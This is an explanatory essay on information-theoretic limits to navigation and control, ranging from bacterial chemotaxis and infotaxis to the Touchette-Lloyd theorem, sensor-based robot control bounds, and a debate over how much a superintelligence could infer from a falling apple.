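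The search can still work when the searcher's model of how odour spreads is somewhat wrong. The algorithm assumes that hits are independent, but in a test with recordings of dye in a turbulent flow, they came in clusters, and the search took about twice as long as it would have with independent hits. But the success rate drops quickly once the searcher severely overestimates or underestimates the properties of its surroundings, according to *Limits on the performance of Infotaxis under inaccurate modelling of the environment* (2014).

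Auconi, Novak and Friedrich (2021), in *Research Notes*, compared infotaxis with two other rules for using the same kind of map, in a task where the searcher tries to stay close to a drifting target. One rule heads for the most likely location, and the other reduces the expected distance as fast as possible. Infotaxis generally kept the searcher closest, although it was the only one of the three rules aimed purely at gaining information. For a searcher without a body, the distance rule kept the map symmetrical, so the searcher never learned which side the target was on. A searcher that planned further might find the source sooner, but the comparison doesn't show how much it would gain, because all three rules look only one step ahead.

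### Searching with less memory

Two studies from May 2026 trained searchers that keep no map. The agent in *Smart strategies to navigate turbulent odor plumes reorienting to local wind* (2026) receives only the time since it last detected odour and the wind direction averaged over a recent period. It has no compass and no prior knowledge of its surroundings. In simulations of two kinds of turbulent flow, it found the source reliably and consistently did better than rules of thumb based on the physics of plumes. Those rules are a much weaker benchmark than a searcher with a full probability map and a correct model of the flow, so it remains unclear how much performance the agent loses by not keeping a map.

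More memory did not always help. In turbulence with no prevailing direction, the agent did best with a particular averaging time, which depended on how long the flow and the odour plume kept their structure. *Emergence of a Flow-Assisted Casting Strategy for Olfactory Navigation* (2026) also reports that a longer memory does not always make a searcher faster. The agent in that study learned to adjust how widely it scanned and the odour level at which it began casting (sweeping from side to side) according to the difficulty of the search.

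### Combining space and time

An infotactic searcher without a body can compare only what it detects at different times. Rode, Novak and Friedrich (2024), in *Information Theory of Chemotactic Agents Using Both Spatial and Temporal Gradient Sensing*, studied an ideal agent that also records where on its surface each molecule lands. The agent combines temporal and spatial sensing as well as possible when molecules arrive at random and its own movement changes randomly. The best weighting of the two followed a single power law that combined both kinds of noise with the agent's size. Spatial sensing contributes more when the agent is large, slow and less able to hold its direction.

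A simpler calculation gives a rough estimate of how far a cell must swim before temporal sensing is as precise as spatial sensing. Suppose a sphere of radius a absorbs r molecules per second while swimming straight at speed v for a time T. By Mora and Wingreen's formula, temporal sensing measures the steepness along its path with a variance of 12/(r v²T³). In a gradient of steepness g, the rate at which molecules arrive at an angle θ from the gradient is proportional to 1 + 3ga cos θ, which gives spatial sensing a variance of 1/(3ra²T). The variances are equal when vT = 6a, or three body lengths. A bacterium with a radius of one micrometre, swimming at 20 micrometres per second, covers that distance in 0.3 seconds, well within a typical run. The surface-crawling *Pseudomonas* that Wheeler and colleagues studied would need more than 15 minutes.

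*Chemotaxis in Bits* (2024), published by Physics of Life, the Dresden research cluster where the team works, states that the power law correctly predicts the sensing mode of 250 cells, from bacteria to slime moulds. Size and speed already separate most cells fairly well, so cells near the boundary would be the hardest test. The team also built a robot that uses the ideal agent's strategy to find a light, and it behaved as the simulations predicted.

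Friedrich (2024) adds in *Bayesian Chemotaxis* that such infotactic agents make their first turn after gaining one bit of information about direction. In a shallow gradient, *E. coli* tumbles dozens of times before gaining that much.

### Training a cell to steer

The ideal agent has unlimited computing power and an exact model of its environment. Alonso and Kirkegaard instead used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a neural network by rewarding it for success. Their cell is a disc with five sensors around its edge that each count nearby molecules. It swims at 5 micrometres per second in two dimensions and can steer, but random turning makes it lose its heading in about 40 seconds. The concentration falls by 1% per micrometre away from the source, a steepness of 10 per millimetre.

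Of the three trained versions, the spatial one receives all five counts but has no memory, the temporal one has a memory but receives only the average count, and the combined one has a memory and receives all five counts. Each version's score is the shortest possible travel time divided by the actual time, averaged over 65,536 runs. An agent that senses nothing scores about 0.02.

In the smallest cells, the combined version did no better than the temporal one. At a radius of two micrometres, the spatial and temporal versions did about equally well, and the combined version beat both. In large cells, the spatial version did far better than the temporal one and came close to the combined one. These results depend on the chosen speed, noise and gradient, so two micrometres is not a general boundary between the spatial and temporal modes.

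At that size, some spatial cells that started far from the source, where molecules were scarce, took a very long time to arrive. Temporal cells rarely got lost, but few arrived quickly. The combined version avoided both problems by relying on its memory far from the source and on its current readings as it came closer.

The value of memory also depended on how the cell used it. When Alonso and Kirkegaard wrote a rule that simply averaged each sensor's past counts, performance collapsed because every turn pointed the sensors in new directions. Averaging helped once the rule corrected old counts for the cell's turns, but averaging for too long still hurt performance. None of the handwritten rules performed as well as the combined network, including one that switched from temporal to spatial sensing at a set concentration.

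The temporal network learned to compare recent readings with older ones, weighting them much as *E. coli* does. It was rewarded only for reaching the source, which suggests that the task itself favours this kind of memory. However, the simulated sensors count perfectly, without receptor binding or the internal noise that dominates in *E. coli*, and the simulated cell uses no resources to maintain its memory.

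By the three-body-lengths rule, temporal sensing should have had a clear advantage at a radius of two micrometres, because the cell covers that distance in 2.4 seconds and keeps its heading for much longer. It probably only tied because the change in concentration along a path shows whether the cell is heading the right way, but not which way to turn. The temporal version dealt with this by always turning left, and turning more sharply when the concentration began to fall.

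### Knowing which way to turn

Betancourt, Leighton and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete turn strategies emerge in information-limited navigation*, calculated how much this missing knowledge limits an agent's speed up a gradient. Their agent moves in two dimensions and loses its heading through rotational diffusion. For each way of turning, they found the highest speed possible at a given information rate from the agent's heading to its turns. The table applies their formulas for low information rates to an agent that acquires 0.001 bits per second and has *E. coli*'s rotational diffusion.

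| Way of turning | Drift at 0.001 bits per second (share of swimming speed) | Limit with unlimited information |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, knowing which side the gradient is on | 8.9% | 100% |
| Reversing | 8.9% | 64% |
| Tumbling to a random heading | 6.3% | 100% |
| Steering, not knowing the side | 4.4% | 100% |

An agent that steers without knowing which side its target is on needs four times as much information to reach the same speed as one that knows. How well an agent can navigate therefore depends on more than the number of bits it receives per second, even when all the information is about its current heading.

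Sudden turns are better than gradual steering for agents that don't know which side their goal is on. Reversing needs half as much information as tumbling to reach the same speed toward the goal, because a reversal turns a bad heading into an equally good one, while a tumble picks a heading at random. But an agent that can only reverse can't correct a roughly sideways heading, so its speed toward the goal never exceeds 64% of its swimming speed. Right-angle turns work best at around 0.6 bits per second, and tumbling works best at higher rates.

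Betancourt and colleagues then let the agent turn by any angle, still without knowing which side to turn toward. At low information rates, the best strategy used only reversals. As the rate rose, it used three angles and then five, but never a continuous range. Accounting for the time lost to each tumble changed the strategies' ranking only when the loss exceeded about 16 seconds at *E. coli*'s rate of rotational diffusion, which is far longer than a real tumble.

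By this measure, *E. coli* would climb shallow gradients faster by reversing than by tumbling. The calculation covers only an agent in open space whose sole aim is to climb a fixed gradient.

### The bacterial pathway as an optimal filter

The same methods can test whether *E. coli*'s own circuit is well designed. Nakamura and Kobayashi (2020), in *A connection between bacterial chemotactic network and optimal filtering*, considered a cell that swims up or down a line and receives noisy readings of the concentration. If Z is the probability that it is heading down, given all its readings so far, the best estimate follows

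dZ/dt = −R(Z − p) + K Z(1 − Z) dY/dt

Here Y is the noisy signal, which rises when the concentration falls, and K sets how much weight the cell gives it. R is the rate at which the cell changes direction, and p is the share of time it spends heading down. The first term pulls the estimate back towards p, because the cell may have turned since the earlier evidence arrived. The second term adds new evidence.

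Apart from the noise, a standard model of the chemotaxis pathway has the same mathematical form as the filter. Receptor activity corresponds to Z, and methylation has the same effect as the first term. On this account, adaptation is how the cell discards old evidence. The filter also specifies exactly how methylation depends on activity, which the standard model does not. After Nakamura and Kobayashi adjusted two parameters, the predicted curve agreed well with FRET measurements, including a gentle slope at moderate activity and a steep one near the maximum.

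The fitted parameters agree less well with how the cell swims. They give an R of about 0.034 per second, which would mean that evidence about the cell's heading stays useful for about 30 seconds. Measured tumbling implies a rate of about 0.3 to 1 per second, 10 to 30 times higher. Nakamura and Kobayashi suggest that cells may tumble less in their natural surroundings, or that more receptors may switch together than the six in their model. Other estimates are 15 to 20, which would raise R to about 0.08 to 0.11 per second and still leave a gap of about threefold or more. The pathway may therefore have the structure of an optimal filter without being tuned for the conditions in which researchers have studied it.

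*Optimal sensing and control of run-and-tumble chemotaxis* (2021), by the same researchers, added control of tumbling. The modeled cell could use its whole history of readings but was penalized for departing from a constant tumble rate. The researchers proved that Z contains everything the cell needs from that history, so the cell can split the task into estimating its direction and then choosing a tumble rate. The best tumble rate rises with Z, as the real one rises with receptor activity. This version also explains the uneven shape of the methylation curve without the first version's assumption that the cell expects to be heading up 72% of the time. But its fit uses a baseline of one tumble every 43 seconds, about one-fortieth of the rate Mattingly and colleagues measured.

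A filter can be optimal even when its input is very noisy, so these results are compatible with *E. coli*'s sensing efficiency of about 1%. That figure reflects how much noise the cell has rather than how well it processes a noisy signal.

### The best worst case

The filter is optimal for a particular gradient and level of noise, but a bacterium encounters many different environments. Celani and Vergassola (2010) address this variety with a theory of a generalist's strategy. *Bacterial chemotaxis as a game against nature* (Vergassola, 2009) describes a game in which the cell chooses how a brief pulse of attractant will affect its later tumbling, and nature then chooses the concentration profile that gives the cell the least attractant. The maximin strategy, which guarantees the cell the most attractant in the worst case, is the response that experimenters observe in *E. coli*.

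*Molecular and functional aspects of bacterial chemotaxis* (Celani, Shimizu and Vergassola, 2011) attributes adaptation to the unpredictable changes in concentration that cells meet along their paths, not to the need to keep the receptors working over a wide range of concentrations. In the filter theory, by contrast, the cell adapts because its own turning makes old evidence unreliable. Both theories reproduce observed features of the response, so a good fit can't show which pressure shaped it. The filter theory also predicts that selection should slow adaptation in a strain that tumbles less often.

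Other goals also lead to responses like the observed one. *The Bacterial Chemotactic Response Reflects a Compromise* (Clark and Grant, 2005) treats the response as a balance between climbing the gradient quickly at first and gathering where attractant is plentiful later.

A strategy with the best worst-case performance is not necessarily the best in any particular environment. In *Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments*, Godány, Khatri and Goldstein (2017) simulated a "speculator" that compares the current concentration with its long-term average. It stays in place by tumbling persistently when the concentration is above average, and swims away when the concentration is below average. The speculator did as well as *E. coli*'s strategy where nutrients formed complex, slowly changing patterns. Its behaviour also matches that of another bacterium, *Rhodobacter sphaeroides*,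 when that bacterium is grown with oxygen.

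## General theorems on information and control

The bound on a bacterium's drift speed holds only for agents that run and tumble, but a few theorems cover any agent that senses and acts. We can use them to separate the general parts of the bacterial result from the parts that depend on the task.

### The Touchette-Lloyd theorem

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published a theorem of this kind in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), and gave a new proof in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004). In their model, a system starts in an uncertain state X. A controller chooses an action C, which may depend on X, and the system moves to a new state X′. The controller tries to make the final state as predictable as possible, so its performance is the reduction in entropy, H(X) − H(X′).

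The theorem compares the controller with blind policies, which use no information about the current state:

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X;C)

B is the largest entropy reduction any blind policy could achieve from any starting distribution, and I(X;C) is the mutual information between the state and the action. Each bit of information the action carries about the state therefore raises the limit by one bit.

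To prove the theorem, suppose the controller has chosen action c. The system is then in one of the states that lead to this choice. A blind policy that always chose c would have the same effect on a system that started in those states with the same probabilities, so the entropy falls by at most B. Averaging over all actions shows that H(X′|C) is at least H(X|C) − B. On average, knowing the action can't increase uncertainty about the final state, so H(X′) is also at least H(X|C) − B. Since H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information, the theorem follows.

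Touchette and Lloyd's simplest controller can either flip a binary digit or leave it alone. Neither action makes an unknown digit more predictable, so B, the most entropy the controller can remove without sensing, is zero. Suppose the digit starts as a fair coin toss. With a perfect sensor, the controller flips every 1 and leaves every 0, using one bit of information to remove one bit of entropy. If the sensor is right only 55% of the time, it provides 0.0072 bits of information, and the controller removes the same amount of entropy.

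A controller can also waste its information. In another of their examples, the controller measures how far a system has moved from its target and moves it back by the measured distance. If the measurement error is as large as the typical displacement, the measurement provides 0.5 bits, but the correction achieves nothing because it replaces the displacement with an equally large error. Moving the system back by only half the measured distance lowers its entropy by the full 0.5 bits. Das and ten Wolde's model cells similarly performed worse when they responded too strongly to a noisy signal.

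Under the theorem, entropy in continuous control can fall no faster than the rate under blind control plus the rate at which the controller gains new information. Some tasks therefore require a minimum information rate, though climbing a gradient does not. If small errors double every second whatever the controller does, the controller needs at least one bit per second to keep the uncertainty from growing.

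### A five-bit guessing game

Suppose a computer secretly picks one of the 32 strings of five binary digits at random, and a player enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. If not, it outputs the string it picked. The player tries to make the output as predictable as possible.

A player who sees none of the secret digits can enter any string except 00000, for example 11111. The output is then 00000 with probability 2/32, never 11111, and each of the other 30 strings with probability 1/32. The output's entropy is 4.94 bits, slightly less than the original 5 bits. A player who sees the first few digits can copy them and enter 1 for the rest.

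| Digits seen | Chance of output 00000 | Final entropy (bits) | Reduction (bits) | Theorem's limit on the reduction (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/32 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 1 | 3/32 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 2 |
| 2 | 5/32 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 3 |
| 3 | 9/32 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 4 |
| 4 | 17/32 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

The limit for a blind player is one bit because B allows any starting distribution. If the secret string were equally likely to be 00000 or 11111, a player who always entered 11111 would get the output 00000 every time and remove one bit of entropy.

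The fifth digit alone lowers the entropy by 2.83 bits. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the total reduction, not the gain from each extra bit. A player who has seen four digits enters a string that carries four bits about the secret string, but removes only 2.17 bits of entropy. When the guess is wrong, the output is the secret string, which reveals the four digits the player copied. On average the output carries 1.89 bits about the player's entry, and this information does not make the output more predictable.

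In some tasks, seeing one bit of information lets a player finish with entropy more than one bit lower than a blind player who starts from the same situation. Suppose the player knows that the secret string is one of two equally likely strings, and that after a wrong guess the computer outputs one of the 31 strings other than 00000 at random. A blind player guesses wrong half the time, which raises the entropy from 1 bit to 3.48 bits. A player who sees a digit that distinguishes the two strings lowers it to zero. The theorem still holds because no blind policy can lower the entropy, even from the best possible starting distribution, and the sighted player lowers it by only one bit. The theorem would be false if B referred only to the actual starting distribution.

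### From entropy to speed

The theorem sets no direct limit on drift speed, because drift carries a population of bacteria up a gradient without making their positions more predictable, and a population that gathered in the wrong place would also have low entropy. But applying the theorem to an agent's heading explains where the square root comes from.

The walker on a line is a simple case. Before each reading, it is equally likely to face the right way or the wrong way, and turning round only swaps the two. If it senses I bits per step, at least 1 − I bits of entropy therefore remain in its heading. Facing the right way with probability ½ + b requires removing at least 2b²/ln 2 bits of entropy, so b, the walker's advantage over chance, is at most about 0.59√I.

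The entropy of the walker's heading falls in proportion to the information the walker uses, while its average progress grows as the square root of that information, as *E. coli*'s drift speed does.

### What one observed bit can unlock

Predictability is also a poor measure of how much choice an agent has over the outcome. An agent that can bring about any of a thousand outcomes on request has more control than an equally reliable agent that can bring about only one. An alternative is to give the agent a randomly chosen goal and measure how many bits of information the outcome carries about that goal. An agent that can reliably produce any of eight outcomes scores three bits, while one whose actions have no effect scores zero.

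We can use this measure to ask how many bits of optimisation one bit of observation can allow. One is a plausible guess, and it is correct for the controller that flips a binary digit. Without a sensor, the controller can't steer an unknown digit towards 0 or 1, but with a perfect sensor it can produce either on request, which scores one bit.

A password lock shows that the guess is wrong in general. Suppose an agent enters a million-bit message and a 50-bit password. The lock outputs the message if the password is right and only zeros otherwise. An agent that doesn't know the password has a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance of entering it correctly, so the output carries about a billionth of a bit about the agent's goal. Observing the 50 bits of the password lets the agent output any message it likes, which raises this to a million bits.

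Each password digit the agent learns doubles its chance of guessing the rest, so the score grows exponentially with the number of digits learned. The first digit adds about a billionth of a bit, and the last adds half a million bits.

This is consistent with the Touchette-Lloyd theorem, which measures something else. For any one message, the agent with the password always produces the same output, so the output's entropy is zero. The agent without the password gets all zeros almost every time, so its output's entropy is less than a ten-trillionth of a bit. The theorem's measure barely distinguishes the two agents because both outputs are almost perfectly predictable. The other measure separates them by a million bits because only one of them can choose its output.

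Replacing entropy with reward in the theorem does not give a useful bound on reward either. The blind baseline allows any starting distribution, including one in which the password is always the same string. A blind policy that enters that string earns the largest possible reward. The inequality therefore holds for every agent, whatever it observes, and we learn nothing from it about the value of information.

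### Limits on reward with a given sensor

A useful bound on reward has to compare the agent with a blind policy in the same situation. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, derived one for robots. In a task with a single decision and a reward between 0 and 1, let q be the best average reward of any blind policy, and let I be the mutual information between the sensor reading and the state. No policy can earn an average reward p above q unless

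p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ I

The left side measures how different p is from q. If the real sensor were replaced with one whose readings were equally varied but unrelated to the state, any policy using it would in effect be blind, and its reward would be at most q. The mutual information I measures how much the real sensor differs from the unrelated one. By the data processing inequality, the rewards can't differ more than the sensors do, so the left side can't exceed I.

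A standard inequality gives a simpler but weaker bound, p ≤ q + 0.59√I. In any such task, 0.01 bits can raise the average reward by at most about 6% of the maximum. This is the closest general counterpart to the bacterium's square-root law, but in many tasks the gain is much smaller than the bound allows.

For tasks with several decisions, Majumdar and colleagues apply the bound repeatedly, from the last step back to the first. They tested it on a standard problem. A robot moves along a row of five squares, with a goal in the middle and lava at one end. At each of five time steps, it earns a reward of 1 at the goal, 0 in the lava and 0.1 elsewhere. It is equally likely to start on any of the four safe squares.

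The robot hardly needs a sensor for this task, because moving left once and then right twice takes it to the goal from any safe square. This fixed sequence earns an average total of 3.425, compared with 4.1 for a robot that always knows its position. When the sensor reported positions at random, the computed bound was 3.5, about 2% above what the fixed sequence earns. The bounds also stayed fairly close to the exact optimum for better sensors. Majumdar and colleagues used several measures of information besides mutual information, and different measures gave the tightest bound at different levels of noise.

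Catching a falling ball is harder to do blind, because the ball is equally likely to drift left or right. The team had no exact optimum for this task, so they compared the bound with the reward earned by a standard controller. As sensor noise increased, the controller's reward fell roughly as the bound predicted. With a perfect sensor, it earned more than the bound allows any controller to earn when sensor noise is at or above a certain level. This proves that noise at those levels limits performance, whatever the software. The comparison does not show how tight the bound is, because a better controller might have closed part of the gap.

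The team compared sensors in the same way for a robot that has to steer between obstacles. With a sensor that measures distance along five rays, no policy can avoid a collision more than 79% of the time, at 95% statistical confidence. A neural network with a 50-ray sensor succeeded about 86% of the time. Such conclusions depend on an accurate model of the sensor's noise, and the calculation requires a lot of computation over many steps because it must consider every possible sequence of actions.

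Pacelli and Theodorou (2026) explain in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle* that the earlier bound becomes loose in tasks where feedback works well. That bound calculates the sensor's information as if nobody were controlling the system. Suppose an uncontrolled state has 100 times the variance of the sensor's noise. A reading then provides up to 3.3 bits. If a good controller reduces the state's variance to that of the noise, a reading provides at most 0.5 bits. The earlier bound uses the larger figure and so overestimates what the controller can achieve.

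Pacelli and Theodorou correct this by calculating cost and information together. A low cost requires keeping the state steady, a steady state limits how much information the sensor can provide, and limited information prevents the cost from falling too far. The bound is the one cost consistent with all three conditions. In a simple problem with a known solution, the bound was more than 80% of the true minimum cost at moderate sensor noise. In a harder problem, where a simulated car had to follow a target, it was informative at every noise level, while a bound based on the uncontrolled system was useless.

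Their correction relies on the same loop between action and sensing that Chen and colleagues and Das and ten Wolde studied in cells. A bacterium that holds its course has more to sense because it produces larger changes in concentration, whereas a controller that holds a system steady leaves its own sensor with less to detect.

### Information about the environment's rules

The information discussed so far has all been about the current state. An agent's policy can also contain information about how its environment works. A cell whose response has the wrong sign lacks this kind of information, however well it senses the gradient.

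In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated how much information of this second kind an optimal policy contains. In their model, an environment has n states, and the agent can take any of m actions in each. The agent always sees the exact state, and its policy assigns one fixed action to each state. An observer who starts out knowing nothing about the probabilities of moving between states, and so treats all possible sets of them as equally likely, gains exactly n log₂ m bits about the environment by learning which policy is optimal.

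The proof starts from the number of policies, which is mⁿ for n states and m actions. Almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy. Swapping the effects of two actions in a state turns an environment where one policy is optimal into one where another is, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possible environments by a factor of mⁿ. With ten states and four actions, this factor is about a million, or 20 bits. The result holds for any reward that depends on the state and is not the same in every state, whether the agent maximises its total reward over a limited time, its long-run average, or a sum that discounts later rewards.

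These bits are separate from the ones a sensor supplies. If a policy takes the same action in every state, its actions carry no information about the current state. Yet that policy is optimal in as many environments as any other, and learning that it is optimal still provides all n log₂ m bits.

Harwood and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the "implicit world model" that optimal behaviour requires, but the number depends heavily on the observer's initial ignorance. A choice among mⁿ policies can't carry more than n log₂ m bits, so the result is also the maximum, and an observer who already knew roughly what each action does would learn less. The theorem also covers only perfectly optimal policies, so it doesn't relate information to performance more generally. A policy with the wrong action in one rarely visited state might earn almost as much reward, but the theorem doesn't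 show how much less information it would contain.

### What sets the exchange rate

The same amount of information can improve performance much more in one task than in another, as two guessing tasks show. In the first, someone guesses a fair coin toss. In the second, one of the two answers is right 90% of the time, so always giving that answer scores 90%. By rate-distortion theory, 0.0325 bits can raise the score from 50% to about 60.6% in the first task, but only from 90% to 91% in the second. Majumdar and colleagues' formula would put the limit for the second task at almost 96%, because it depends only on the score achievable without information and the number of bits.

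The difference arises because neither answer to the coin toss is better in advance, so even weak evidence is a reason to choose one. The gain grows as the square root of the information. In the second task, evidence is useful only if it is strong enough to overturn the usual answer, and for small amounts of information the highest possible gain is roughly proportional to the number of bits. A sensor that is right 55% of the time adds five percentage points in the first task and nothing in the second, because the usual answer is still about 88% likely to be right when the sensor contradicts it. A bacterium in an unknown gradient is in the same position as someone guessing a coin toss, since without sensing it has no reason to prefer any direction.

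The tasks in the table differ in how much an improvement in information helps.

| Task | Measure of performance | Effect of more information |
|---|---|---|
| Making a state predictable | Entropy removed | Limit rises by one bit per bit |
| Guessing a coin toss, or climbing a shallow gradient | Score above 50%, or drift speed | Grows as the square root |
| Guessing when one answer is usually right | Score above the usual answer's | At most roughly proportional, for small amounts |
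| Opening a lock, one digit of the password at a time | Chance of success | Doubles with each bit |
| Steadying a system whose errors keep growing | Whether uncertainty stops growing | Can't succeed below a threshold rate |

Reward can also grow exponentially with memory when memory is scarce. Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, studied how much reward an agent must lose if it can store only B bits between decisions. In one of their tasks, an agent tracks an object that moves around a ring of K positions. As with the password, near misses earn nothing, so the agent must name the exact position. Some readings give the position, while others give only the latest movement, so the agent has to remember where the object was. With error-free readings and a memory size that divides K evenly, the best agent is right on a fraction 2ᴮ/K of the steps where it sees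 only the movement. On a ring of 64 positions, it is right on an eighth of those steps with three bits of memory, half with five bits and all of them with six.

Even within one task, sensors that provide the same number of bits can lead to very different success rates. Suppose a sensor always reveals 25 of the lock's 50 binary password digits. The agent's chance of opening the lock in one try is about 3 in 100 million. Another sensor reveals the whole password half the time and nothing otherwise. It also provides 25 bits on average, but the agent succeeds at least half the time. Majumdar and colleagues' formula limits the success rate with any 25-bit sensor to about 52%, so the second sensor is close to the best possible.

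The task sets the most reward per bit that any sensor could achieve. This limit depends on the rewards for being right, nearly right and wrong, and on how well a blind policy already does. The sensor determines how many bits the agent gets and how close it comes to the limit. Tishby and Polani's *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions* presents a method for calculating the trade-off between information and reward in tasks with many steps. The method combines the standard recursion for finding the best policy with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm to find the least information an agent must process in its decisions to earn a given reward. The result is a curve for each task, and its slope, the reward gained per extra bit, can change along the curve.

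## Applying the bounds to artificial agents

The general theorems apply to machines as well as cells, so an artificial agent with a poor enough sensor must do badly at some tasks. Establishing whether any real agent is close to such a limit is harder. Mattingly and colleagues could compare *E. coli*'s speed with the highest speed its information allows because the cell's goal is simple, its progress is visible, one known signal matters, its kinase activity is measurable, and its noise keeps the information rate finite.

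The table compares three kinds of artificial agent on the same conditions. Its entries are inferences from how people usually build such agents, not experimental results.

| Condition | Robot | Game-playing agent | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known goal | Usually, since designers set the task | Yes, to win or score | Partly, since requests can be ambiguous |
| Measurable performance | Yes, for most laboratory tasks | Yes | Only for tasks with checkable results |
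| Identified relevant signal | In narrow tasks, such as an object's position | Yes, the state of the game | Seldom, since a page of text contains many facts |
| Readable internal state | Yes, software can record it | Yes | Recordable, but hard to interpret |
| Noise | In real hardware, but often not in simulation | Often none | Only if the model picks its words partly at random |

Noise is the easiest condition to overlook. Chen and colleagues point out that an information flow can be infinite if an agent's behaviour is a deterministic function of what it senses, or if its actions deterministically affect what it senses next. If an agent always changed its action at the instant its signal changed, the signal would specify the time of the action with infinite precision. Computers work in discrete time steps, so the measured flow stays finite, but its size depends partly on the step length.

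Recording a noiseless internal state causes a similar problem. A one-megapixel colour image contains up to 24 million bits. A neural network could preserve nearly all of them in its first layers and still use only the position of one object. Researchers could add noise to the network, but the measured information would then depend on how much they added.

The bacterial speed formula, a square-root law, would not apply even to an agent that met all five conditions, because it assumes responses that barely change how the agent moves. A good robot or game player responds strongly, so researchers would need a different bound, such as the one Majumdar and colleagues derived for robots.

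### The narrow-interface argument

A blogger, billjackson7, in *Interface bound agents #3*, argues that intelligence can't make up for a narrow connection to the world. The argument starts from the capacity of a noisy channel, which is the most information it can carry:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N) bits per second

Here B is the range of frequencies the channel carries, in hertz, and S/N is the signal power divided by the noise power. By the data processing inequality, no computation on a sensor's readings can add to the information they contain about the world.

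A telephone line that carries frequencies up to 4,000 hertz, with a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise, has a capacity of about 40,000 bits per second. An agent that samples the same sound once per second can reconstruct only frequencies up to half a hertz. This reduces the capacity to about 5 bits per second, enough to follow slow Morse code but not speech.

The same reasoning applies to actions. In billjackson7's example, a robot has to put ten objects in chosen places on an eight-by-eight grid. Each place takes six bits to specify, or sixty bits in total, so a robot that receives commands at one bit per second needs at least a minute. If vibration moves the objects out of place within about ten seconds, the robot can never finish.

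The argument about information is sound, but the number of bits a task requires depends on what is still undecided. If the ten objects are interchangeable, specifying the arrangement takes about 37 bits instead of 60. If the arrangement is always the same and the robot's arm has a stored routine for it, one command is enough. A narrow interface therefore limits competence only in tasks that require more new information than it can carry in the time available.

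### Knowledge that replaces sensing

Suppose an agent has to find a key in one of 1,024 rooms. If the key is equally likely to be in any of them, identifying the room takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. If the agent has learned in training that the key is always in room 700, it needs no bits. If the key is in room 700 on 90% of days and equally likely to be in any other room on the remaining days, the agent needs about 1.5 bits on average.

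An agent that can accept some failures needs less information. *InfoPO* (2026), which describes a way to train language-model agents to ask users useful questions, includes a formula for the least information needed to identify one of M equally likely options with a probability of error δ:

I ≥ log₂ M − h(δ) − δ log₂(M − 1)

where h(δ) is the entropy of an event with probability δ. To find the right room 90% of the time takes at least 8.5 bits, and to find it half the time takes at least 4. The formula does not apply to the agent that knows about room 700, because to that agent the rooms are not equally likely.

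Stored knowledge doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because the information reached the agent earlier, through training data or natural selection on its ancestors. A limit on present sensing therefore applies only to what training could not have revealed. If someone moves the key to a random room every morning, even the best-trained agent needs 10 new bits each day. An agent that samples sound once per second can't transcribe an unfamiliar speech, but it could probably tell which of two familiar recordings was playing.

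### How much a mind could infer from very little data

Even when an agent needs new information, it might need much less than people expect, as Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in the story *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that delivers one bit per second. After about seven weeks, 4.2 million bits have formed a single picture. Human scientists study it for ten years and are left with two main theories. The first 128 bits of a second picture are then enough to favour the theory that both pictures show objects in a five-dimensional space.

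Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to how much an agent can learn from each bit of data. One more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, and a bit that is uncorrelated with a quantity provides no information about it. But he thinks this limit is far above anything humans achieve. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

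If only the number of bits mattered, an agent could plausibly identify the right theory from very little data. A thousand ideally chosen bits could single out one theory from all those that take a thousand bits to write down, and a single webcam frame can contain millions of bits.

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, replied in *Could a Superintelligence Deduce General Relativity from a Falling Apple?* (2023) that most of these bits are irrelevant to the question. The first few frames might reveal that solid objects exist in three dimensions and that they accelerate. After that, each frame mostly repeats the last, so frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

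The effects that would confirm a theory of gravity are also far too small for a webcam to record. By Newton's law, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move about a nanometre towards the other in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is ten times smaller because it doesn't divide by the apple's mass.) A gentle breeze exerts billions of times more force on an apple than the other apple's gravity does. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a heavy ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out the wind.

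Other explanations fit the video as well as Newton's, which requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple. The camera could be in an accelerating spaceship, the ground could pull on everything with a force unrelated to mass, or the scene could be a simulation with its own physics. The pictures of an apple and grass that titotal used were generated by software that included neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

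The two writers disagree partly because they discuss different claims. titotal asks which theory the frames would make probable, while Yudkowsky's wording requires only that general relativity be under consideration. A superintelligence might well invent the equations for general relativity, but it could do that without seeing an apple. Newton's and Einstein's predictions for an apple falling near the Earth differ by roughly one part in a billion, so both predict the same pixels. The video therefore can't help any viewer, however intelligent, choose between the theories, and how the viewer ranks them depends on what it believed beforehand.

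titotal therefore has the stronger case about what the frames could teach, and Yudkowsky's own condition about uncorrelated bits supports it. Yudkowsky is right that a limit on information need not be low. But a large amount of data may contain little about a particular question. titotal adds that no real AI would be as cut off as the one in the example.

### Choosing what to sense

An agent can often decide what to observe next. If the agent looking for the key can only open doors, the first door provides 0.011 bits on average, and finding the key takes about 512 doors. If it can ask whether the key is in the first 512 rooms, the answer provides a full bit, and ten questions that each halve the remaining rooms are enough to find the key. Both agents receive one yes-or-no reading at a time, but the agent that can ask about groups of rooms learns about 90 times as much from its first reading.

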